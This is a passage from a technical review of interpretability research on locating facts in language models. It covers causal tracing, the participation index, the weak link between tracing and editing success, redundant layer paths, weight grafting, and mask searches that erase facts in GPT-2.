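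Averaging causal traces over many facts makes the effect look broader than it is for any one fact, because the effect peaks in different places for different facts. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. When the best ten-layer window was chosen for each fact, restoring feed-forward outputs raised the answer's probability to 23.6% on average, close to the clean 27.0%. The single window that worked best on average raised it to only 15.0%. Part of this difference comes from luck in choosing the best of many windows.

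### What restoration detects

A repair restores the answer only if it is enough by itself in the corrupted run. As with the toy networks, causal tracing therefore detects interchangeable copies but misses parts that work only together.

Repairing parts one after another and keeping the earlier repairs doesn't fully solve this. Chen and colleagues describe a search that first restores one of two parts that work only together. Nothing changes, so the search marks that part as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring the second part then brings the answer back, so the search marks only the second part as relevant. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines both directions of the experiment. It classifies a connection as part of an AND gate if only corrupting the clean run reveals it, and as part of an OR gate if only restoring the corrupted run does.

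Restoring a single component can also repair an output that depends on a long chain of computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring only the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, because its clean value already reflects what the head copied. Restoring only the head does not, even though the head is necessary.

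A trace of the residual stream can look broad even when only one layer supplies the information. Suppose layer 10 writes the information about Seattle and layer 30 reads it. The information is in the stream after each of the 20 layers from 10 to 29, so restoring the stream at any of them could bring the answer back. A researcher who wants to count contributing layers should therefore restore what each block adds to the stream, not the stream's running sum.

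Even then, a successful repair does not show that the restored parts are sufficient on their own, because the researcher has not ablated the rest of the network. All the parts that process the words "is in downtown" still work normally. A fact may therefore need many parts even when the trace shows one strong peak.

### Turning a trace into a number

One way to summarize how widely the effects extend is the participation index. If restoring layer i has effect eᵢ, then

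participation index = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)² / (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²).

If k layers have equal effects and the rest have none, the index is k, so it gives an effective number of layers. Physicists and economists use various forms of this index as a general measure of concentration. It was not part of the original tracing method.

If five layers of a 48-layer model have an effect of 0.20 each and the other 43 have an effect of 0.02 each, the effects add up to 1.00 + 0.86 = 1.86, and their squares add up to 0.20 + 0.0172 = 0.2172. The index is then 1.86² / 0.2172, or about 16 effective layers. If the researcher treats the small effects as background and sets them to zero, the index falls to 1.00² / 0.20 = 5.

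The difference matters because the 43 layers with a background of 0.02 may each contribute a little, in which case dropping them hides almost half of the summed effect. Or the small values may come from the method, for instance because any clean value makes a garbled run slightly more normal. The index can't distinguish these cases, so a report should give both figures and the cut-off.

Negative effects cause a different problem because they can push the index below one, which makes no sense as a count of layers. For example, effects of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 give an index of 0.25 / 0.75, or a third of a layer. Meng and colleagues found negative effects at some positions in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. It is better to report such effects separately.

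The index also measures something other than spread as defined here, as the toy networks show:

| Network | Effects of restoring A, B and C separately | Participation index | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-of-three | 0, 0, 0 | Undefined (0/0) | 3 |
| Two-of-three | 0, 0, 0 | Undefined (0/0) | 2 |
| One-of-three | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

For the one-of-three network, the index counts the copies, so it matches the size of the smallest erasing set instead of the smallest sufficient set. Three parts that each supplied a third of the score would also have an index of 3. The sizes of the effects help distinguish the two cases. Five layers that each recover a fifth of the lost probability look like partial contributors. If each recovered 90%, they would more likely be copies or successive steps in one chain, but the index would still be 5.

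### Noise, constants and swapped subjects

Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, but instead of adding noise to hide the subject, they used their optimal ablation method to replace its token vectors with a constant. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts so that restoration would recover as much of the answer as possible, then compared the two methods on the rest. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% in the clean run to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant.

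The constant gave a much sharper trace. For windows of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt, the effects were:

| | Noise | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| Highest effect of any window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average effect of windows centered on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The peak is about three times the middle-layer effect with noise and 25 times with the constant. In a hypothetical 48-layer trace with five values at the peak level and 43 at the middle-layer level, the participation index would be about 39 with the noise figures and about 9 with the constant. The real curves have values in between, but the same model and facts could clearly look diffuse under one method and concentrated under the other.

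Li and Janson fitted the constant to make restoration succeed, which partly explains the higher peak. The lower background is harder to explain this way. Using the constant also showed that attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each had an effect above 8% by themselves, much more than the other layers. Noise had obscured these single-layer effects.

Researchers can also swap the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with swapped subjects. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on the window size.

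They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact. Their evidence comes from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. In the clean run, the heads that copy the answer gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. An earlier group of heads steers these copying heads. Restoring that earlier group fully repaired the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

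Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, but they don't conclude that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peak. A swap, like any counterfactual prompt, reveals only the parts that respond to the difference between the two subjects, whereas noise can remove even the information that the subject is a landmark. A flatter trace after a swap may partly reflect this narrower comparison.

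The choice of score also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle ones. After a swap, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total when they scored the answer's probability, but only 1.22 times when they scored the gap between the two answers. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The 0.77 means that the middle tokens mattered more than the last one, so even the best-known finding from causal tracing depends partly on the score.

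### Restoring several layers at once

Restoring a window of layers makes weak effects visible, but it also widens the trace. If only layer 20 matters, the spread on the plot comes entirely from the window size. Ten different ten-layer windows include layer 20, so the plot shows ten equal effects and the participation index is 10. With five-layer windows, the index is 5.

Restoring a window of layers can also raise the peak effect. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several feed-forward blocks together with the sum of their separate effects. When they corrupted the input with noise, the joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. One explanation is that the layers do something together that none can do alone. Another is that restoring a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. Only the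 first would be evidence that the fact depends on several layers.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that windows also distort results at the ends of the network. With a window of ten, the value plotted at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the value at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, so layer 5 has an advantage over the layers below it. A researcher who wants an effective number of layers should start with single layers and use windows only if the single-layer effects are too small to measure. Comparing two window sizes would then show how much of the apparent spread comes from the window.

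### Tracing and editing

If a trace shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing effects with editing success only after averaging over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They traced 652 facts that the model completed correctly, using noise and restoring five feed-forward layers at a time. For each layer, they kept the largest effect at any token.

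They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, such as moving a university from Spain to Sweden, and repeated this at eight layers across the model and at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J. Their main measure of success was

rewrite score = (probability of the new object after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

A rewrite score of 1 means the model became certain of the new object. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts with stronger traces there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

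Because replacing a fact differs from finding and deleting it, Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit. The one closest to deletion, fact erasure, lowers the probability of the true object. They tested it with four editing methods on the 489 facts whose true object had a probability of at least 0.02 before editing. Two of the methods were ordinary training restricted to small weight changes, in either one layer or five. The other two were ROME and the related MEMIT, which divides the change among several layers. The table gives the share of the variation in erasure success that each factor explains.

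| Editing method | Tracing effect alone | Layer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, one layer | 2.8% | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Training, five layers | 2.5% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| ROME | 1.9% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| MEMIT | 1.9% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Knowing where a fact's trace was strongest barely helped predict where an edit would erase it. The relation was closest in an artificial task called fact forcing, where the edit makes the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, as in causal tracing. Even there, the trace improved the prediction by at most 3.2 percentage points.

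Tracing also added little to the erasure results on reworded prompts, where the layer left much of the variation unexplained. The layer alone explained 53.7% of the variation for ROME and 58.6% for MEMIT, and adding the trace raised these to 53.9% and 58.7%. The earlier figures might understate the value of tracing, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little room for one fact to do better than another.

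Hase and colleagues also considered whether facts might be spread so widely that an edit at any layer would change part of them. They repeated the analysis on 74 facts with concentrated traces, meaning that at most three layers besides the strongest had at least half its effect. The 48-layer example above has four, so it would just miss this cutoff. For ROME, the edited layer alone explained 92.7% of the variation in rewriting success, and adding the trace raised this to 92.9%. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of questions, and when they located facts by setting values to zero instead of restoring them.

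Their explanation is that tracing finds where the model carries information about the fact while it processes a prompt, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. A change at one layer may override information that other layers supply. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," but leave it as a hypothesis and limit their conclusions to short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where ROME edits work better on average.

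If they are right about overriding, an edit that blocks the answer on its way to the output can score as well on erasure as one that deletes the information.

### Later tests of the mismatch

In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) followed the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" through GPT-2 XL by converting the residual stream into token scores after each layer. In the original model, the first sign of South Africa among the ten most likely tokens appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely token at layer 24. The edit seems to have overridden the original fact by adding a new, earlier route to an answer instead of changing what the old route produced. This is a single example, although they report a similar result from editing layer 7, the layer indicated by the causal trace.

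Benz and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt can move the peak of its trace to a different layer. The peak for the Eiffel Tower's location was at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the phrasing, and the peak for the Space Needle was at layer 14 or 18. They picked these examples by hand, so it is unclear how common this is. When the peak does shift, one prompt isn't enough to identify the layer to edit, and averaging over prompts makes the fact look more spread out than it is for any one prompt.

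In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ask how much a successful edit reveals about where a fact is stored. They argue that a fair assessment of a location needs the best possible intervention there. By that reasoning, a failed edit may only mean that the editing method was poor. A successful edit reveals little unless it is compared with edits at other locations, since ROME succeeded at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried. Hochman and colleagues argue that a fact can have several separate sets of sufficient layers, so there may be more than one location to find.

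Park and Jo (2026) give the most detailed recent comparison in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. These models fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In two of them, LLaDA and Dream, causal tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating facts, one of which set feed-forward outputs to zero. The rank correlations were between 0.90 and 0.98. But the correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98 for LLaDA and only 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, the tracing effects faded after the early and middle layers, while edits worked across a much broader range of layers.

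The result for LLaDA is consistent with that of Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo compared curves averaged over many facts, and neighboring points on those curves share most of their layers, so a high correlation is easier to reach. An average trace may therefore suggest a good general region for edits, as it did for LLaDA, without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

Park and Jo also found weaker traces in the diffusion models than in ordinary models of the same size, even for facts to which both gave similar probabilities. LLaDA's peak was 18–57% as high as that of its counterpart, Llama 3 8B. They conclude that the diffusion models distribute recall over more layers and positions. A lower peak alone can't establish this, since halving every effect in a trace would halve the peak without changing the participation index. The shape of the whole trace is better evidence, and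 they also describe it as more diffuse.

Some editing methods still rely on tracing. For each model, *Moir* (2026) edits the seven neighboring layers with the largest total tracing effect. Park and Jo instead tried edits at every window of four layers on 500 facts set aside for the purpose, and chose the window that worked best on the original and reworded prompts. This takes more computation, but it directly measures how well the edits work. A developer removing a fact would also need to test whether the unedited layers can still supply it.

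## Finding separate sets of layers or weights that are each enough

To find out whether unedited layers can still supply a fact, a researcher can search for several sets of layers that can each produce the answer without the others. Hochman and colleagues did this for facts that two models learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. For facts that a model learns afterwards, a researcher can compare the weights from before and after it learned them, then copy the changes into the earlier version a few layers at a time.

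### Lock, isolate and skip

Hochman and colleagues follow the subject's name through the network. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they look for a set of layers that can process the name well enough for the model to answer "German". They work in three steps:

1. Lock the subject. They take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them into all the higher layers, so those layers can't develop them any further. In the Merkel example, layer 9 is the earliest at which the model still answers "German".
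2. Isolate a path. They run the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and record the internal values. They then return to the Merkel prompt. The first layer on the path receives the unprocessed vectors for "Angela Merkel", and each later layer on the path receives the output of the one before it. The layers in between receive the values from the Gates prompt.
3. Skip as many layers as possible. Starting from the unprocessed vectors, they look for the highest layer that can take them directly and still lead to "German". A jump to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but a jump to layer 4 works. From layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. They continue until locking the latest output gives the right answer or the path reaches layer 9.

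To look for an alternative path, they repeat the third step without the ceiling at layer 9, so the jumps can go much higher.

The test is demanding because the skipped layers carry misleading information about Gates, but it covers only the subject's tokens. Every layer still processes the rest of the prompt normally, so the length of a path doesn't measure how distributed the fact is.

### Two paths for most facts

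Hochman and colleagues searched for paths on 2,000 prompts for each model. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly and whose answer was a single token.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average last layer of main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
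| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Prompts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The path lengths include the unprocessed vectors as a step, so the average main path has about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. Two-thirds of LLaMA's main paths run through the first few layers without skipping any, so the evidence that recall skips layers is much stronger for Qwen. A hybrid path joins the early layers of the main path to the later layers of the alternative path.

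The vectors at the end of a path are often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues gave those vectors to all the higher layers but kept the Gates values in the lower ones, the model failed on 44.5% of LLaMA's main paths and 56.05% of Qwen's. Later tokens must therefore be reading the subject at earlier steps too. In LLaMA, 50.1% of main paths and 80.6% of alternative paths had at least one layer that needed to pass information to later tokens. About 15% of paths in both models needed this at the very first layer, where the researchers did not expect the answer to be available yet. Perhaps the later tokens sometimes pick up only who the subject is, and layers working on those tokens look up the language, in which case at least part of the fact would come from outside the path.

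### How much redundancy the paths show

The search is greedy, so it takes the longest jump available at each step and never goes back. Suppose the longest first jump is to layer 6, after which the model also needs layers 7, 8 and 9. A shorter first jump to layer 4, followed by one to layer 9, might give a two-layer path, but the search would never try it. The search also looks for only two paths per prompt, one below the ceiling and one without it. Hochman and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on redundancy.

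In another respect, the results may make the model look more redundant than it is, because an alternative path only has to differ from the main one and can still share layers with it. If one path uses layers 2, 3 and 5 and the other uses layers 3, 8 and 11, disabling layer 3 breaks both.

In a second version of the search, the skipped layers received a copy of the subject's own vectors from the preceding step of the path instead of the Gates values. The alternative paths then ended later, at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen, but their lengths hardly changed. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting signals about Gates force the model to work out the answer earlier. The number of layers in an alternative path therefore seems fairly stable, but a developer can't treat the particular layers as the location of a second copy.

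It is also unclear whether the model normally uses these deeper layers, which Hochman and colleagues say may be remnants of training. Even if it doesn't, a developer removing the fact would still have to deal with them, because they could act as a backup.

The paths may explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found between tracing and editing. If the name has to go through several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, even one in a layer that doesn't store the fact. For example, spoiling the output of layer 4 would break the Merkel path even if the information about German came in at layer 8.

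This is plausible, but Hochman and colleagues did not edit any facts to test it. They could compare edits at layers on a fact's path with edits at layers that the path skips. The explanation also seems to fit edits that replace a fact better than edits that erase one. An edit that inserts a new answer can override both paths, whereas one that only blocks a step in the main path might leave the alternative working.

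### Many circuits, one mechanism

A model can have many sufficient sets without having many copies of a fact. Suppose recall takes three steps, and either of two interchangeable parts can perform each step. Choosing one part for each step gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sufficient sets, each of which stops being sufficient if any part is removed. But ablating both parts for any one step erases the fact, so the smallest erasing set has two members. The hybrid paths fit interchangeable parts at each step at least as well as they fit two separate copies.

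Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, so it didn't involve stored facts. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control set. They searched for a circuit three times in each condition, which gave 75 circuits across the models. The search removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the model's output hardly changes.

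The circuits performed the same function with largely different connections. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared an average of only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits for different bands. Yet a circuit from one search was almost exactly as accurate on the words from another search of the same band as on the words from its own search, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band helped with the other bands 81–97% as much as with their own band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

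The same tests could detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt: copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on feed-forward blocks. Circuits for the same rule shared 78.9% of their connections, compared with 21.1% for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

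Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches return different circuits. The search may be unstable, one mechanism may have several minimal descriptions, or the model may really contain redundant mechanisms. They argue that specific evidence for redundant mechanisms can come only from deliberately ablating several of the circuits.

Hochman and colleagues provide partial evidence for separate sufficient sets of layers, because each path has to work while the skipped layers process the wrong subject. If neither path contains the other, the model can answer using either path without at least one layer that the other needs. This is better evidence of redundancy than getting different results from two searches, but it doesn't show that the two paths store the fact separately. To test that, a researcher could disable all the layers that only the main path uses, then those that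 only the alternative uses, and finally those they share.

Working with whole layers can also hide that two paths through the same layer may depend on different neurons. Keeping a whole part can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this effect on the connections common to all five conditions. When they kept every outgoing connection from each part involved, instead of only the chosen ones, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

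### Copying changed weights back

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts, gives researchers something they lack for most pretrained facts: a version of the model from just before it learned the fact. Call the old weights W and the new ones W′. To test whether the changes in a part C are enough, a researcher copies only those changes into the old model and measures

gain(C) = score(old model with C's new weights) − score(old model).

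The reverse test restores C's old weights in the new model to see whether the fact disappears. In a 32-layer model, restoring the first 24 layers produces the same network as copying the new model's last 8 layers into the old model, so one experiment can serve as both tests.

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used such tests on OLMo 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They taught it 20 invented facts about where people live, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and separately 20 about mayors, such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe". They asked for these facts directly, and also asked questions that required combining them with something the model already knew, such as which language people speak in John Doe's city, or who is mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple.

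The researchers scored the model by the average rank of the right answer among all possible answers, where 0 is perfect and about 9.5 is chance. In the table, "copied" means they trained all the layers and then restored the original weights outside the listed layers. "Trained" means they trained only the listed layers.

| Layers with new weights | Residence, direct | Residence, with language | Mayor, direct | Mayor, with landmark |
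|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, copied | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| Last 8, copied | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| First 24, trained | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Last 8, trained | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

After ordinary training, the changes in the first 24 layers were enough to answer the direct questions. The changes in the last eight were nearly enough for the mayors, with the right name ranked second on average, but not for the residences. But when Feng and colleagues trained only the last eight layers, the model learned both sets of facts perfectly. The last eight layers can therefore hold the residence facts, but ordinary training put most of that information elsewhere. This may be why successful edits reveal so little about where a fact was stored, since an edit can show that a layer can hold a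 fact without showing that it did so before.

The two groups of layers also help answer different questions. To work out which language people speak in John Doe's city, the model has to recall Tokyo early enough for later layers to use it, so changes in the last eight layers come too late. For the temple question, the model must work out that the temple is in Tokyo before it can recall the mayor, so changes in the first 24 layers come too early. A fact about a mayor therefore looks redundant if the researcher asks for it directly, but not if the question names a landmark instead of the city. Restoring only the last eight layers would largely prevent the model from answering the temple question while barely affecting its answer to the direct one.

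Copying weight changes can also transfer a way of using facts. Feng and colleagues invented a relation between people and cities and assigned an animal to each city. They first taught a model which person went with which city, then which person went with which animal. They copied the weight changes from the second stage into a model that had learned different pairings of people and cities. The average rank of the animals that matched the new pairings improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that copied changes from training on the animals alone, the rank was 8.38. The copied changes evidently taught the model to get from cities to animals, not only which person went with which animal.

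### Copying weights for some tokens only

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, extended the method by switching between old and new weights as the model reads a sentence. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on invented facts about which actors had appeared together. They then had the models complete sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most likely tokens.

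Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token of the prompt nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough to perform well. The model could therefore attach the co-star to the first actor's name while reading that name, or look up the co-star just before answering.

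These two routes through the prompt may rely on the same copy of the fact in the weights, because a layer applies the same weights to every token. To find the parts behind the second route, Nief and colleagues used the fact that models trained on "A starred with B" usually fail to learn that B starred with A. They trained one model on a single order of the names and another on both orders, so both models learned the type of sentence but only the second learned the reversed facts. They then copied weights from the second model into the first at the last token only. In Gemma and Llama, copying just the feed-forward blocks and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. This route was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

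In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single heads and neurons from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model. They point out that a part can look important in activation experiments because it gathers or amplifies signals from elsewhere, even if its own weights don't hold the ability. Copying weights avoids this confusion, but it locates only the difference between the two models. This limit also applies to facts. A model without a given fact can already read names and produce words, so a small set of copied weights that adds the fact is not the smallest set of parts that could produce it with everything else ablated.

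### From fine-tuned facts to pretrained ones

The general location of the changes probably carries over to pretrained facts. Feng and colleagues found new information mainly in early and middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's name and in late layers at the last token. This broadly agrees with earlier studies of pretrained facts. Nief and colleagues got similar results for invented actors, real actors, and real films whose casts they had shuffled, so the pattern doesn't depend on the names being new to the model.

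The amount of redundancy depends on the training, so it is less likely to carry over. When Nief and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower and mixed in other text, the name alone and the last token alone each became less effective. The same happened in Gemma when they used 20 real Wikipedia articles about recent films, although the two together still recovered nearly all the performance. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo could learn the facts equally well at a higher learning rate but be worse at using them in two-step questions. That ability was also weaker in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.

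How the training text presents a fact also affects whether a model can use it later. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models that memorized biographies almost perfectly in pretraining. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer almost none about the other half. Adding varied versions of the biographies to the pretraining text improved these answers. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) finds that even facts a model can recall differ in how well they support new inferences after fine-tuning. Recall predicted this less well than whether a simple linear calculation could extract the fact from the model's internal values before fine-tuning.

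A fact from pretraining may have appeared in thousands of documents over a long period, while the model was also learning everything else. Comparing two saved versions of the model would show all the changes between them, not just those for that fact. Training a model on a few repetitions of an invented sentence is not a reliable way to estimate how many layers store a fact from pretraining.

Researchers could still use fine-tuned facts to check the methods they apply to pretrained facts. They could teach a model a new fact, use the weight changes to establish which layers are enough to supply it, and then search for paths as Hochman and colleagues do, without using the old weights. If the search missed any of those layers, it could miss such layers for pretrained facts too.

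## Searching for the smallest mask that erases a fact

A search over whole layers is manageable because a model has only a few dozen of them. But a model has millions of weights, too many to ablate in every combination, so researchers train a mask, a list of zeros and ones marking which weights to remove. Training adjusts the mask to erase the fact, preserve other knowledge, and remove as few weights as possible. The weights removed by any mask that erases the fact form an erasing set, so their number is an upper limit on the size of the smallest such set. It is harder to tell from masks how many copies of the fact a model has.

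### Training a mask

Bayazit and colleagues trained masks for four sizes of GPT-2. Their search gives each weight an adjustable number l, and at every training step it computes

s = σ((l + noise) / τ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and τ controls how close to the two ends the results tend to fall. If s is above 0.5, the weight's mask value is 1 and the search sets the weight to zero for that step. Otherwise the weight stays as it was. A weight with l = 0 has an even chance of removal, while one with l = −3 has a chance of about 5%. The noise makes the search try many combinations.

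Training calculates how the loss would change if each number moved slightly, but because of the cut-off at 0.5, a slight change in l usually doesn't change the yes-or-no decision. The search therefore runs the model with the yes-or-no value and uses the smooth value s to decide how to adjust l, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

The loss has four terms:

- **Suppression** measures how far the remaining model is from giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability when asked for the target facts.
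- **Control facts** measures how far its predictions on other facts have moved from the original model's.
- **Language** measures the same change on ordinary Wikipedia text.
- **Size** is the average of σ(l) over the weights, which is the share the search expects to remove.

The first three terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, and the full loss is

1.5 × suppression + control facts + language + λ × size,

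where λ starts at 2 and rises to 3 in the second half of training.

Each term in the loss keeps the search from taking a shortcut. Bayazit and colleagues measured the model's confidence by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical probability of the right word, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a probability of 1%. On three groups of facts, masks trained with the full loss raised perplexity by 378 on the target facts and 1.6 on the control facts. Without the control-facts term, the increases were 21,141 and 1,698, because the search had damaged the model's recall of facts in general. Without the language term, perplexity on ordinary text rose by 25.9 instead of 0.5.

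The suppression term rewards a model for giving "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" equal probability, which goes beyond forgetting a fact. Someone who had forgotten the capital of France would still guess a city. The mask may therefore include weights that only help the model produce the right kind of word.

### What the masks removed from GPT-2

Each mask targeted a group of facts. Seven groups came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and had 11 to 19 facts each, such as "a chart is a map." Three came from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge, and had 36 to 40 facts each. Bayazit and colleagues applied the masks only within the upper half of the layers, and not to components such as the token vectors or the final conversion to word scores. The table shows the average changes for the WordNet groups in GPT-2 small.

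| | Weight mask | Random weights | Neuron mask | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maskable parts kept | 98.6% | 98.6% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Rise in perplexity, target facts (from 162.4) | 590.9 | 24.3 | 715.9 | 23.8 |
| Rise in perplexity, control facts (from 73.2) | −0.2 | 14.6 | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| Rise in perplexity, ordinary text (from 37.7) | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 8.3 |

The weight masks did more than twenty times as much damage to the target facts as random removal of the same number of weights, and almost no damage to the control facts. Masks made of whole neurons suppressed the targets slightly more, but they also harmed the control facts more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the same neurons help with both sets of facts. The neuron masks also removed a larger share of the network, which may account for some of the damage.

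Even a mask that removes a small percentage of the weights removes a large number of them. The upper half of GPT-2 small has about 42 million maskable weights, so a mask that keeps 98.6% of them removes about 600,000 to erase a group of fewer than 20 facts.

The masks also did not erase the facts outright. They lowered the log-probability of the right word by 1.1 on average, which cuts a probability to about a third of its original value. Across the seven groups, the remaining probability ranged from about 12% to 55% of the original. A developer who needs to remove a home address would want more complete erasure. Many of the facts were already missing from the intact model under a strict test of whether the right word comes first. Its perplexity of 162 means that it typically gave the right word a probability of only 0.6%, and the word's average rank was about 45th.

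The suppression was also weaker when the wording changed. On 20 other phrasings of the facts, the masks for three groups raised perplexity by 492 to 916. GPT-2 small started with a perplexity of about 3,231 on these less natural phrasings, so average perplexity rose by only 15–28%. The absolute increases were similar in size for the original wording, but there perplexity roughly tripled for the same three groups.

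There is direct evidence that the search misses better masks. Bayazit and colleagues also tried masking every layer, using four groups of facts. The best possible mask should then be at least as good, since the search could still choose one confined to the upper half. Yet the search found worse masks. The increase in target perplexity fell from 870 to 243, and the increase for control facts rose from 0.4 to 11.8. Results also varied with the random seed, the number that fixes the noise. For the group of facts about kinds of change, perplexity rose by 39 with one seed and 1,406 with another.

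### Masks from different random seeds

Repeated searches for the same facts selected mostly different weights. With three seeds, only 3–4% of the weights in any mask appeared in all three. Elhelo and colleagues cite this study among those suggesting that different sets of parts can encode the same knowledge. If those sets hold separate copies of a fact, a developer who applied one mask would leave the other copies in place.

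But a mask that erases a fact is not a copy of it. As the toy networks showed, an erasing set must include a member of every sufficient set, so erasing a fact stored in two copies requires damaging both. Two erasing masks with no parts in common are easiest to find when the fact instead depends on many parts at once, and breaking any one of them erases it.

Suppose recall depends on a chain of 1,000 weights, all necessary. Three searches that each remove one weight would almost certainly remove different ones. Now suppose the model has two such chains, either of which can supply the answer. Each search must then remove one weight from each chain, which it can do in a million ways, so the masks would again have almost no overlap. But the smallest mask would now contain two weights instead of one.

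The overlap in GPT-2 was small but well above chance, since three random masks of this size would have almost no weights in common. However, masks for three different groups of facts, trained with the same seed, had an overlap of 3.56%, nearly the same as the overlap between masks for the same facts trained with different seeds. Most of the common weights therefore probably have little to do with the particular facts. Masks for all the groups were densest in the same places, including a few attention heads in the first and last of the masked layers, which would also produce some overlap. Removing only the weights common to all three seeds raised target perplexity by just 7.9, so these weights don't account for most of the masks' effect.

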